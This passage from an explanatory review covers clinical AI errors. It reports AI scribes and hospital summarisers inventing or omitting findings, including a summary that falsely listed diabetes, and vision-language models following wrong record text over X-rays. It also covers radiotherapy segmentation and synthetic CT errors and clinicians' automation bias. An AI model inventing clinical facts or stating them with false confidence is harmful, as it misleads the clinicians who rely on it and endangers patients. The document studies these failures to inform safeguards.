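The 31.3% also depends heavily on the reviewers. On a fifth of the notes, Fox and colleagues replaced the instruction to refute errors with a more lenient one, to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%. Even with the strict instruction, one of the two reviewing models, used alone, found errors in 55% of these notes. Two clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine. "One in three" therefore counts only notes with errors that strict review did not reject, and many others contain something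 a clinician would correct.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an invention. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that medical inference differs from fabrication. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported lowered the flagged rate on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

Studies also differ on whether omissions or inventions are more common. Fox and colleagues cite two comparisons, one in which Anderson and colleagues tested five products on 14 simulated consultations, and another in which Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check language models' notes sentence by sentence. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories.

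| Study | Unit | Omissions | Invented or wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 618 confirmed errors | 23% | 63% |
| Anderson and colleagues | All errors found | 76% | At most 24% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences | 3.45% of those in the transcripts | 1.47% of those in the notes |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | 2,160 items of information | 10 (0.5%) | 36 (1.7%) |

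Fox and colleagues suggest that different counting methods could explain why omissions make up a much smaller share of errors in their study than in earlier audits, where the share ranged from 54% to 86%. Their experiment only partly supports this, because changing the reviewer or the instruction moved the share between 22% and 34%. Any larger effect would have to come from how the audits searched for errors.

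Results agree more closely when researchers count notes with errors rather than sentences with errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found omissions in 18%, compared with 15.4% in the Fox audit. Rates per sentence can look deceptively low. If 1.47% of sentences contain invented information and these errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one.

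Models seem to invent less when their input is complete. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) gave three models every relevant clinical fact and had them write letters asking insurers to approve a treatment. It reports no confirmed clinical hallucinations in 135 letters, although only five were manually reviewed in detail. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), models had to read Indian outpatient prescriptions, and none came close to zero inventions in the medication entries. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented more content overall than GPT-5.6, partly because it filled in more fields.

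### Summaries that use little of the record

A hospital record may contain hundreds of notes, and software that summarises it has to choose which ones to use. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a generative tool built into the patient record, across seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a summary of their preprint, the tool wrote 706 summaries and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

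The researchers split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 small units of content, and an automated detector marked 11.79% of the units as hallucinations. That comes to about 7 of the 60 units in an average summary. Because the percentage is a share of units, it doesn't show that 88% of summaries were free of hallucinations, as the headline's "twelve percent of time" could suggest.

The detector needs more testing. It agreed with physicians on 96.95% of units, but the check covered only five summaries. If that level of agreement held across all the summaries, the true error rate could range from about 9% (if all disagreements were false alarms) to about 15% (if all were missed errors).

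The tool used 5.8% of the notes, but it may have missed less than 94% of the information because notes repeat one another. Even with 78% duplication, though, 22% of the text would be new, nearly four times the share of notes that the tool used. The selection or wording also varied between runs. When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

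A Stanford pilot found far fewer invented details. Eleven hospital physicians received nightly draft summaries from a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechTarget reports omissions in 25% of the summaries the physicians assessed, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The missing details included events after the draft was written and data stored outside the notes, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). The drafts could also fill gaps in a doctor's knowledge. Stanford University (2026) describes one that highlighted a patient's anaemia, which mattered for later care but wasn't central to the hospital stay.

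The two studies used different tools and counted errors differently. A detector that checks every unit will find errors that a busy physician overlooks, and it may classify some of what the Stanford physicians called inaccuracies as hallucinations.

Some of the Stanford omissions concerned diagnostic uncertainty. If a doctor writes "possible pneumonia, awaiting tests" and the summary contains only "pneumonia", the next doctor reads a firm diagnosis, even though every word of the summary comes from the record.

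Fortune (2025) reports that a man in London received an invitation to diabetic screening because an AI summary in his record falsely listed diabetes. The summary also contained a false entry for suspected heart disease and a made-up hospital address. NHS officials called the case a one-off human error.

### Notes and summaries by clinicians

Clinicians' own notes also have gaps and errors, so AI notes should be compared with them. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study of 97 visits, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* by Palm and colleagues, which found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written ones. However, the physicians worked from recordings, so they may have made errors that a doctor in the room would avoid.

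AI notes often compare better with clinicians' notes on thoroughness than on accuracy. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, and the AI versions scored higher than the clinicians' notes for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). A larger comparison by Reddy and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, tested eleven AI scribes and 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. The human notes scored higher on every measure of quality.

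Results for hospital summaries have also varied:

- *Stays of 3 to 6 days.* In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared summaries of 100 stays without knowing who or what had written them. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that the models made more omissions and inaccuracies, while physicians were as likely to include unsupported content.
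- *General medicine admissions.* In a pilot at NYU Langone, residents edited AI drafts less than physician-written ones, but senior physicians found more inaccuracies in them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.
- *Stays of 7 to 21 days.* At Stony Brook University, reviewers preferred the AI summary for 95% of 60 stays and found fewer omissions in it, as UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases* reports. Both kinds of summary contained errors.

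The Stony Brook system may have done better because it was designed with clinicians for this task and because long stays leave people with much more to read. Even if the two kinds of note had equal error rates, they would differ in that a clinician who writes her own note knows which questions she didn't ask.

### Diagnosis from an incomplete case

Missing facts should change a diagnosis in a predictable way. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of breathless patients have an embolism, and that recent surgery multiplies the odds by 4, a swollen leg by 3, and the absence of swelling by 0.7.

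| What the record contains | Chance of embolism |
|---|---|
| Surgery and a swollen leg | 57% |
| Surgery, with nothing about the legs | 31% |
| Surgery and "no leg swelling" | 24% |

If nobody examined the woman's legs, the right answer is a 31% chance and a request to examine them. If a scribe fills the gap with "no leg swelling", the estimate falls to 24% and there no longer seems to be a reason to request the examination.

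Experiments show that language models readily treat false details in a case as true. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a test in which a single made-up term could lead a chatbot to give a detailed, decisive answer. A safety reminder in the prompt cut such errors nearly in half. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports on a later study, with more than a million prompts and nine models, in which the models could repeat false claims from realistic hospital notes. These experiments added facts rather than removing them, and a model that flags a strange term may still miss the absence of a routine one.

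### When text outweighs the image

An error in the record can also affect how software reads a new scan. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave eight models chest X-rays with text from the patients' records and asked whether each X-ray was abnormal. Half of the 1,000 cases were abnormal. The researchers then removed the image or the text, or swapped in the image or text of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

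| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen-2 VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching image and text | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| Image only | 67% | 68% | 50% |
| Right image, opposite text | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Right text, opposite image | 82% | 82% | 80% |

The first four rows show accuracy for the patient in question. The last row shows how often the answer still matched the patient described in the text after the image had changed.

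If the text is right 83% of the time, a model that ignored the image and followed the text would score 17% when given the opposite text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost exactly 17%. Telling models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. The models had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't ask for missing text or point out the conflict. The study didn't measure their confidence.

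The experiment's design favours text because the text came from radiologists' reports, and the dataset's diagnostic labels were produced by software that reads those same reports. A model that relies on the text will therefore do well as long as the report belongs to the right patient. The result is most worrying when a hospital record contains another patient's report or an invented finding, because the new X-ray may do little to correct the error.

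Restrepo and colleagues also added up to five earlier reports, mostly on other parts of the body, such as a knee or wrist. GPT-5 wrote these reports to be normal when the current X-ray was abnormal, and abnormal when it was normal. With all five added, accuracy fell from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5. These losses don't come from irrelevant history alone, because one of the five reports was on an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one, and a radiologist would also have taken that report into account.

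## How input errors reach doses, implants and operations

Suppose the nodule on the breathless woman's scan turns out to be cancer, and her doctors choose radiotherapy. An error in a report affects her only if someone acts on it, but an error in a radiotherapy plan goes straight into a calculation that sets where the beams point and how strong they are.

### From the planning scan to the beam

Radiotherapy planning starts with a CT scan of the patient in the treatment position. A doctor or a program then outlines the tumour and the organs at risk, which are healthy organs the beams could damage. Doctors extend the tumour outline to include nearby tissue that may contain cancer cells, which gives the clinical target. Adding a safety margin gives the planning target. An optimiser, a program that searches for good beam settings, fits the dose to these outlines, and the machine delivers it in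 daily sessions called fractions.

A typical course for head and neck cancer delivers 70 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) in 35 fractions. If breathing blurs the planning scan and hides 3 mm of tumour, all 35 fractions target the wrong outline.

### Why the optimiser treats a doubtful boundary as exact

The optimiser compares candidate plans by adding up penalties. For organs at risk, a common form is

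$$F = \sum_s \frac{w_s}{|V_s|} \sum_{i \in V_s} \max(0,\ d_i - D_s)^2$$

Here *V_s* is the set of small cubes of tissue inside the outline of organ *s*, *dᵢ* is the dose to cube *i*, *D_s* is the organ's dose limit, and *w_s* is its importance. A similar term penalises too little dose in the target.

Each cube is either in the set or out of it. A doctor may think that a cube at the edge of a smear has a 60% chance of being spinal cord, but the formula has no place for the 60%. Software can produce maps of segmentation uncertainty, but this optimiser uses only the line. (Some planning methods optimise over many possible patient positions instead of one.)

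The best-scoring plan is often one whose dose falls steeply just beside the boundary line, because such a plan treats the whole target and still spares the organ. Misplacing that line changes the dose there by roughly the slope of the dose times the size of the error. A 2 mm error changes the dose at the boundary by 8 Gy where the dose falls by 4 Gy per millimetre, but by only 0.2 Gy where it falls by 0.1 Gy per millimetre.

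### The safety margin

The margin allows for errors in position. Many hospitals calculate it with a formula named after the physicist Marcel van Herk:

$$M = 2.5\,\Sigma + 0.7\,\sigma$$

*Σ* is the standard deviation of systematic errors, which stay the same in every fraction, and *σ* is the standard deviation of random errors, which vary from day to day. As *Markerless dynamic tumor tracking (MDTT) radiotherapy using diaphragm as a surrogate* explains, systematic errors move the whole dose away from the target, while random errors blur the dose. The formula is meant to give 90% of patients at least 95% of the prescribed dose throughout the clinical target. The 2.5 comes from the three-dimensional normal distribution, in which 90% of patients have a total shift smaller than 2.5*Σ*.

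With *Σ* = 2 mm and *σ* = 3 mm, the margin is 5 + 2.1 = 7.1 mm. If segmentation adds an independent systematic error of 2 mm, *Σ* rises to √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 mm and the margin to 9.2 mm. *PTV margin definition in hypofractionated IGRT of localized prostate cancer* includes contouring error in the same way, by adding the squares of independent errors. Around a ball-shaped target 3 cm across, the wider margin increases the treated volume by 31%, and all of the extra tissue lies outside the target. If the hospital keeps the 7.1 mm margin, the share of patients with full coverage falls from 90% to about 63% under the formula's assumptions.

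The formula assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent, that the target moves without rotating or changing shape, and that the dose fits the planning target closely. Even a small segmentation error doesn't fully fit these assumptions, because it usually displaces part of the boundary rather than the whole target. A gross failure, such as an outline that includes the wrong organ or stops halfway, doesn't fit them at all.

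If one outline in 100 is wrong by 30 mm and the rest are perfect, the errors have a standard deviation of about 3 mm, which would raise the margin in the example from 7.1 to 11.1 mm. That margin is wider than 99 of the patients need and still far too narrow to cover the 30 mm error in the other one.

An early measurement suggests that gross failures occur more often than a normal distribution predicts. Temple and Rowbottom (2024), in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, compared software outlines of four head and neck organs with manual ones in 500 patients. They counted a failure when the overlap was more than three standard deviations below its expected value. A normal distribution would put about 3 of the 2,000 outlines that low, but they found 24 true software failures (1.2%). The comparison is rough, because overlap scores aren't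 exactly normal. Fifteen of the failures came from unusual anatomy and four from dental artefacts. In one patient, the outline of a salivary gland stopped at the level where the dental artefacts appeared. Temple and Rowbottom excluded another 20 apparent failures because the manual outline was the poor one.

Van Herk now considers target definition the most important remaining uncertainty. In an abstract for the congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO 2026), he writes that observers' outlines of brain metastases vary by about 1.5 mm even in the most accurate treatments. He argues that resources should go to this problem rather than to ever more advanced motion control.

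### What segmentation errors do to the dose

Researchers measure the effect in two ways. They can rerun the optimiser with the software's outlines and calculate the dose the real organs would receive, or they can keep the existing plan and check whether the software's outlines give the right dose figures for it. The second method shows whether a doctor would be misinformed about a plan, but not how the optimiser would have changed that plan.

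In *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy*, Bauer, Weinhold and colleagues (2026) used the first method for 25 patients with head and neck cancer. They replaced the manual organ outlines with uncorrected software outlines but left the targets unchanged. The average dose to the targets changed by less than 1 Gy, and doctors judged all 25 plans acceptable.

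In one patient, however, the maximum dose to the spinal cord rose from 34.6 to 45.0 Gy, against a limit of 50 Gy. The doctor had drawn the cord only 1–2 mm wider than the software had. The next largest increase was 3.0 Gy. Four radiation oncologists had given the software's spinal cord outlines the highest average score of any organ (6.0 out of 6), so the outline's appearance gave little warning of the higher dose. The comparison treated the doctor's outline as correct, although it may have been the less accurate one. The software's maker supplied it and employed at least one of the authors.

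Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, deliberately included scans with metal artefacts in a test of RatoGuide. The software's outlines got their lowest ratings on these scans. In the male pelvis, average overlap with manual outlines was 0.87 for normal anatomy and 0.75 for patients with an artificial hip. Pacemakers, however, didn't make heart outlines worse, so a visible artefact doesn't always mean a poor outline.

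Tozuka and colleagues then used the second method on 34 pelvic plans. In 5 cases for the bladder and 7 for the rectum, the software's outline made an acceptable plan appear to break a dose limit. In one case it hid a real violation, because the software had left out part of the rectum next to the high-dose region and so understated the near-maximum dose by 4.25 Gy. A false alarm takes up staff time, but the hidden violation could have led to an injury. Some of the authors hold stock in the manufacturer, but that is no reason to doubt a result unfavourable to it.

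### Good overlap, wrong dose

Most segmentation studies report the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines *A* and *B*:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

A Dice score of 1 means that the two outlines are identical. Suppose a rectum has a volume of 60 cm³, and the software omits 1 cm³ right beside the prostate. The Dice score is still 0.99. But one of the limits in Tozuka and colleagues' study applies to the 2% of the rectum that receives the highest dose. Here that is 1.2 cm³, so the software has left out most of the tissue that this limit protects.

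Finnegan, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool*, found a mismatch of this kind in 223 patients. They measured surface Dice, the share of the two boundaries that lies within 3 mm of each other, and compared the dose to the hottest 2 cm³ of each organ.

| Organ | Surface Dice | Average error in the dose to the hottest 2 cm³ |
|---|---|---|
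| Spinal cord | 0.89 | 8.5% |
| Pharyngeal constrictors (swallowing muscles) | 0.86 | 8.7% |
| Rectum | 0.78 | 1.0% |

The rectum had the worst overlap and by far the smallest dose error. The duodenum had a surface Dice of only 0.32, but its dose figures usually agreed well. The largest error was 32 Gy. Some of the disagreement in the study came from different definitions of an organ, not from failures to find it.

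Averages can also hide a few very large errors. *A semi‐automated workflow for cohort‐wise preparation of radiotherapy data for dose‐response modeling* reports that the median difference in near-maximum heart dose with one AI product was 2.5% of the prescribed dose, but in one patient it was 64%.

The link between overlap and dose seems stronger for targets than for organs at risk. *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy* reports moderate correlations (0.46 to 0.63) between geometric scores for the target and how closely the dose fitted it. For organs at risk, *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* cites a study of 20 patients in which most organs showed little or no correlation. This makes sense because the optimiser fits the dose to the whole surface of the target, while only the part of an organ near the beams affects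 its maximum dose.

### CT images made from MRI

MRI shows soft tissue better than CT, so doctors often use both to plan radiotherapy. *Application of synthetic computed tomography based on a deep learning model* reports that aligning the two can introduce errors of up to 5 mm. Hospitals can avoid this step by planning on MRI alone, but MRI doesn't measure the electron density needed to calculate the dose. Software therefore produces a synthetic CT, an estimate of what a CT scan would have shown. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology* reports that several hospitals already use this routinely for prostate cancer.

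*Synthetic CT imaging for pelvic and abdominal MR‐only radiotherapy* found that the synthetic images resembled statistical averages of the training data. They lost small calcifications and gas pockets, and the abdominal model often underestimated ribs. These losses may matter little when calculating a photon (X-ray) dose, though a radiologist would object to them. A photon beam weakens gradually along its path, so a small error in density has a small effect on the dose.

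Tulip, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Computed Tomography generation using deep-learning for female pelvic radiotherapy planning*, found an average difference of 0.2% in the near-minimum dose, and 90.4% of points passed a strict test that combines tolerances of 1% in dose and 1 mm in position. However, averages don't show the patients with the largest dose differences, who matter most here. In a study of 66 children described in *Deep Learning and Multidisciplinary Imaging in Pediatric Surgical Oncology*, five plans exceeded the 2% difference the researchers considered acceptable.

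Errors in a synthetic CT matter much more for protons than for photons, because protons stop at a depth that depends on the tissue they pass through. If the synthetic CT gets the density wrong, the dose drops off at the wrong depth. *Innovative approaches in precision radiation oncology* reports average dose deviations of about 1% for photons, but shifts in proton range of up to 5.6 mm in liver cancer and 7.5 mm in prostate cancer. The larger shift exceeds the 7.1 mm margin in the earlier example, although proton plans normally include a separate allowance for range.

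A synthetic CT can also change the outlines a doctor draws. *Validating clinical feasibility of MRCAT and deep learning‐based synthetic CT images* shows a cervical cancer patient for whom a doctor drew different outlines on the synthetic and real scans, which led to different dose distributions. A study that uses the same outlines on both scans would miss this effect.

### Scans with missing edges

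Some patients don't fit inside the scanner's field of view. *Evaluation of the high definition field of view option* reports that 28% of one group's patients extended beyond a 50 cm field. The tissue outside the field still absorbs radiation, so the planning software needs the position of the skin. *Latent space reconstruction for missing data problems in CT* explains that the scanner measures this tissue from too few angles to reconstruct it properly, and that the missing data also cause artefacts near the edge of the measured area.

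Older software extends the measurements with simple shapes, such as a cylinder of water fitted to the edge. AI methods fill the gap with anatomy learned from other patients. Because of the null space described earlier, a natural-looking shoulder may be 2 cm too thin and still fit the measurements.

As a rough illustration, a photon beam loses about 3% of its strength per centimetre of tissue. If the completed scan shows 2 cm too little tissue in the path of one beam, the software overestimates that beam's dose to the tumour by about 6%. If the beam supplies a quarter of the total dose, the overall error is about 1.5%. The error is larger when more beams pass through the region the AI filled in. There seems to be much less direct evidence on how AI-completed scans affect dose than there is on synthetic CT.

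Treatment-room scanners can have even narrower fields. *Prior-FOVNet* describes one type with a field of 40 cm, so a scan meant to check the patient's outline may also miss the part that the planning scan cut off. Dental scans use small fields partly to reduce the patient's radiation dose. *Field-of-View Extension in Dental Cone-Beam CT via Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) proposes extending such scans with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This avoids the extra radiation, but the added anatomy is an estimate.

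### Crowns, dentures and drill guides

Dentists increasingly use a handheld scanner instead of taking an impression. The scanner records the visible surfaces of the teeth and gums, and software joins the recordings into a 3D model, removes any tongue or cheek the scanner picked up, and repairs small defects. Larger gaps are also common. *Automatic Point Cloud Patching of Intraoral Three-Dimensional Scanning Based on Deep Learning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that fills in missing regions for orthodontic planning.

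*Mapping the Influence of Artificial Intelligence in Prosthodontics* warns that when software fills gaps in a dental scan, the danger is at the edge of a tooth prepared for a crown, where a small error can spoil the fit. A filled gap in the middle of a smooth tooth may do no harm. The review also cites laboratory evidence that AI assistance makes scans of a full row of teeth more precise, so the software can improve a scan overall and still get the edge wrong.

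Tolerances for dental restorations are much smaller than in radiotherapy. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Prosthesis Restoration* cites a comparison of scanners in which the average gap at the edge of the restoration was 53 µm, with a standard deviation of 31 µm. The accepted maximum is 120 µm. If the gaps were normally distributed, about 1.5% would exceed it. These results support the use of digital scans, but they don't show how well a crown fits when software has invented part of the edge. An extra error of 100 µm, negligible in a radiotherapy plan, would push an average gap over the limit.

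Even a scan that records every visible surface can lack information needed to make a denture, because the denture's border has to fit soft tissue that moves when the patient speaks or chews. According to *AI–driven reconstruction of maxillary complete denture bases*, conventional impressions capture this movement better than a static scan, and a denture made only from a scan may hold less well or need more adjustment.

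Errors can also grow between a surface model and an operation. Suppose a surgeon drills through a 40 mm guide that rests on the patient's teeth, and a repaired patch in the model leaves one end of the guide 1 mm too high. The guide tilts by about 1.4 degrees, which moves the drill tip sideways by about 0.5 mm at a depth of 20 mm. The surgeon may notice that the guide rocks or doesn't sit flush, and dentists can try in a crown before cementing it. A radiotherapy patient can't feel that a dose is in the wrong place, so staff have to find the error by other means.

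### What each safeguard can catch

Radiotherapy departments already use several checks. Clinicians review the outlines, a second program or a measurement checks the calculated dose, and repeat scans in the treatment room show the patient's position. The table shows which errors each check can be expected to catch, given the information it uses.

| Error | Review of outlines | Independent dose check | Repeat imaging |
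|---|---|---|---|
| Organ outline stops at an artefact | Yes, if the reviewer checks those slices | No | Only if staff compare the outline with the new scan |
| Smear hides part of the tumour | Perhaps, with help from another scan | No | Perhaps, if the new scan is clearer |
| Wrong density in a synthetic CT | Unlikely | Only with a separate source of density | Sometimes |
| Invented body edge | Perhaps | No, if it uses the same scan | Yes, if the field is wide enough |
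| Error in the dose calculation | No | Yes | No |
| Patient in the wrong position | No | No | Yes |

A dose check that uses the same scan and outlines as the treatment plan can confirm that the dose was calculated correctly even if the plan is for the wrong anatomy. Repeat imaging has a similar limit. The Society of Radiographers' *Updated guidance for image-guided radiotherapy* (2021) describes it as a way to minimise uncertainty in delivery, and notes that other uncertainties remain. If the target outline is wrong, better alignment does not correct it, and the patient still receives the wrong plan.

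Catching most segmentation errors depends on reviewing the outlines. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) reports that NICE, Britain's health technology assessor, approved nine products in 2023 on condition that a professional reviews their outlines. The college considers clinician review the only method that can detect one-off failures, and advises reviewers to prioritise areas where an error would most affect the dose. It also recommends peer review of target outlines. Peer review may be a weaker check when both doctors start from the same software outline. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* finds that such software makes doctors' outlines more alike, but similar outlines can share a mistake.

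Temple and Rowbottom argue that people easily miss errors as rare as 1%. They also argue, in disagreement with the college, that departments may soon be able to replace full manual inspection with checks aimed at likely failures. But the 1.2% failure rate is per outline, and the product they tested can outline 22 organs. If every organ had that failure rate and failures were independent, about 23% of patients would have at least one failed outline. The true share is probably lower, because one artefact can spoil several outlines in the same patient, but a department would still see such patients regularly.

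## Why clinicians fail to override a confident output

Radiotherapy departments rely on a doctor to catch a bad outline, and most other clinical AI output also goes to a person who can override it, meaning reject or change it before acting on it. When that person accepts a wrong output, researchers often blame automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. But a doctor who receives a clean image and a firm label may have no such evidence, in which case her mistake has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

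### Four conditions

To override an output that rests on a bad input, a clinician has to notice the defect (*N*), know that it affects this output (*K*), have separate evidence about the patient (*S*), and have the time and authority to act (*A*). She needs all four, so the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{override}) = P(N)\,P(K \mid N)\,P(S \mid N,K)\,P(A \mid N,K,S)$$

If a clinician must complete four steps to override a bad output, and each succeeds 70% of the time (an invented figure), she overrides 24% of bad outputs. If software cleans up the image and she notices only 10% of the defects, the figure falls to about 3%. Even if she completed every later step perfectly, it would be only 10%.

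A clinician can't notice a defect in a scan if she gets only the report, or if reconstruction has removed the smears from the image. Once a clinician has signed a note drafted from a recording, nobody has much reason to play the recording again.

Doctors also can't reliably tell from looking at an image whether software will fail on it, as the earlier tests with pacemakers and wrist X-rays showed. They rarely get the information they would need to judge this.

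Separate evidence has to come from outside the damaged input, such as from an examination or a repeat scan, and not from a second program's reading of the same images. Hiding the original input makes every output harder to check, and according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check.

Even a doctor with good evidence that an output is wrong may not be able to act on that evidence. Someone treating a suspected embolism may have only minutes to decide, and a junior doctor may need a senior colleague's agreement to go against a report.

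### When following the software is the reasonable choice

In a hypothetical example, a doctor and a software tool each read the same 1,000 scans to make a diagnosis with two possible answers. Of these scans, 350 are poor, the share Khera and colleagues found in Boston. The other figures are invented. On good scans, the software is right for 90% of patients and the doctor for 80%. On poor scans, the software is right for 60% and the doctor for 70%. The doctor and the software make their errors independently.

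| | Good scans (650) | Poor scans (350) | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and software disagree | 169 | 161 | 330 |
| Software is right | 117 | 63 | 180 |
| Doctor is right | 52 | 98 | 150 |

A doctor who can't tell good scans from poor ones does best to follow the software every time, which gives her the right answer in 180 of the 330 disagreements. If she could tell them apart, she would follow it on good scans and override it on poor ones, and be right in 215. Without that information, 35 more patients are misdiagnosed. Training her to resist automation bias wouldn't prevent these errors, because she is already making the best choice she can with what she knows.

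In another 42 patients with poor scans, both are wrong. They agree, so nothing prompts anyone to look again.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Most experiments test a simpler situation, in which the input is intact and only the advice is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known one, a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings from a simulated system that they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

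| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with unaided reading, so part of each gap may reflect the benefit of right advice. A product that was wrong 30% of the time would also be unusual, and according to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice. Still, very experienced radiologists with the mammogram in front of them gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong.

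In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations in the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

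Experience therefore gave complete protection in the aneurysm study but only partial protection in the mammography experiment. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because a reader can look at the artery under a mark and recognise a normal variant, whereas a BI-RADS category is a judgement with no single spot to check. The small number of readers, only nine, may also explain some of it. Either way, checking a mark against the image helps an expert only if the image is accurate.

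### Changing one's mind about an X-ray

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a real network that they knew to be unreliable. It had performed well on its own test images but poorly on X-rays from a hospital in Australia. Fifty-four radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers were each assigned three of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm or hand. They first decided whether the X-rays were abnormal, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the network, and finally saw its diagnosis with a confidence percentage.

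The network was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. It called one abnormal examination normal with 99.3% confidence, so a high percentage on the screen did not rule out an error.

Because every answer was yes or no, the reported accuracy also gives the share of answers that matched the AI's diagnosis before and after people saw its feedback.

| Group | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
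|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% before, 57.3% after | 41.0% before, 50.6% after |
| Radiographers | 50.5% before, 65.2% after | 31.4% before, 35.7% after |

Students moved towards the AI by 13.0 points when it was right and by 9.6 when it was wrong, so they distinguished only weakly between good and bad advice. Radiographers moved by 14.7 points when it was right and by 4.3 when it was wrong. Students also reported changing their minds more often after seeing the AI's diagnosis (32.7% of responses, against 19.3% for radiographers).

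On abnormal examinations, participants' average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the heatmap, which was supposed to help them judge the network's reasoning. Accuracy rose to 72.4% once they also had the diagnosis. These results fit a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

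The harm from wrong advice is less certain than the benefit from right advice. Rainey and colleagues found statistically significant changes when the AI was right and when the X-rays were abnormal, but their figures for wrong advice rest on only 92 final decisions. They collected the data in 2021 through an online survey that 43% of participants opened on a phone. Accuracy before any AI feedback was about 52%, close to chance. People with so little confidence in their own reading may rely on advice more than they would at a proper workstation.

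### Errors planted in a language model's advice

Language models give advice in fluent prose, with reasons. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of whether doctors would catch errors in such advice. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

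*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors in the trial who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

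Those averages include three cases without planted errors. If the errors lowered performance only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training were not enough, but it can't show whether the training helped, because everyone received it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again planted errors in three of six cases and found that warning signals raised scores.

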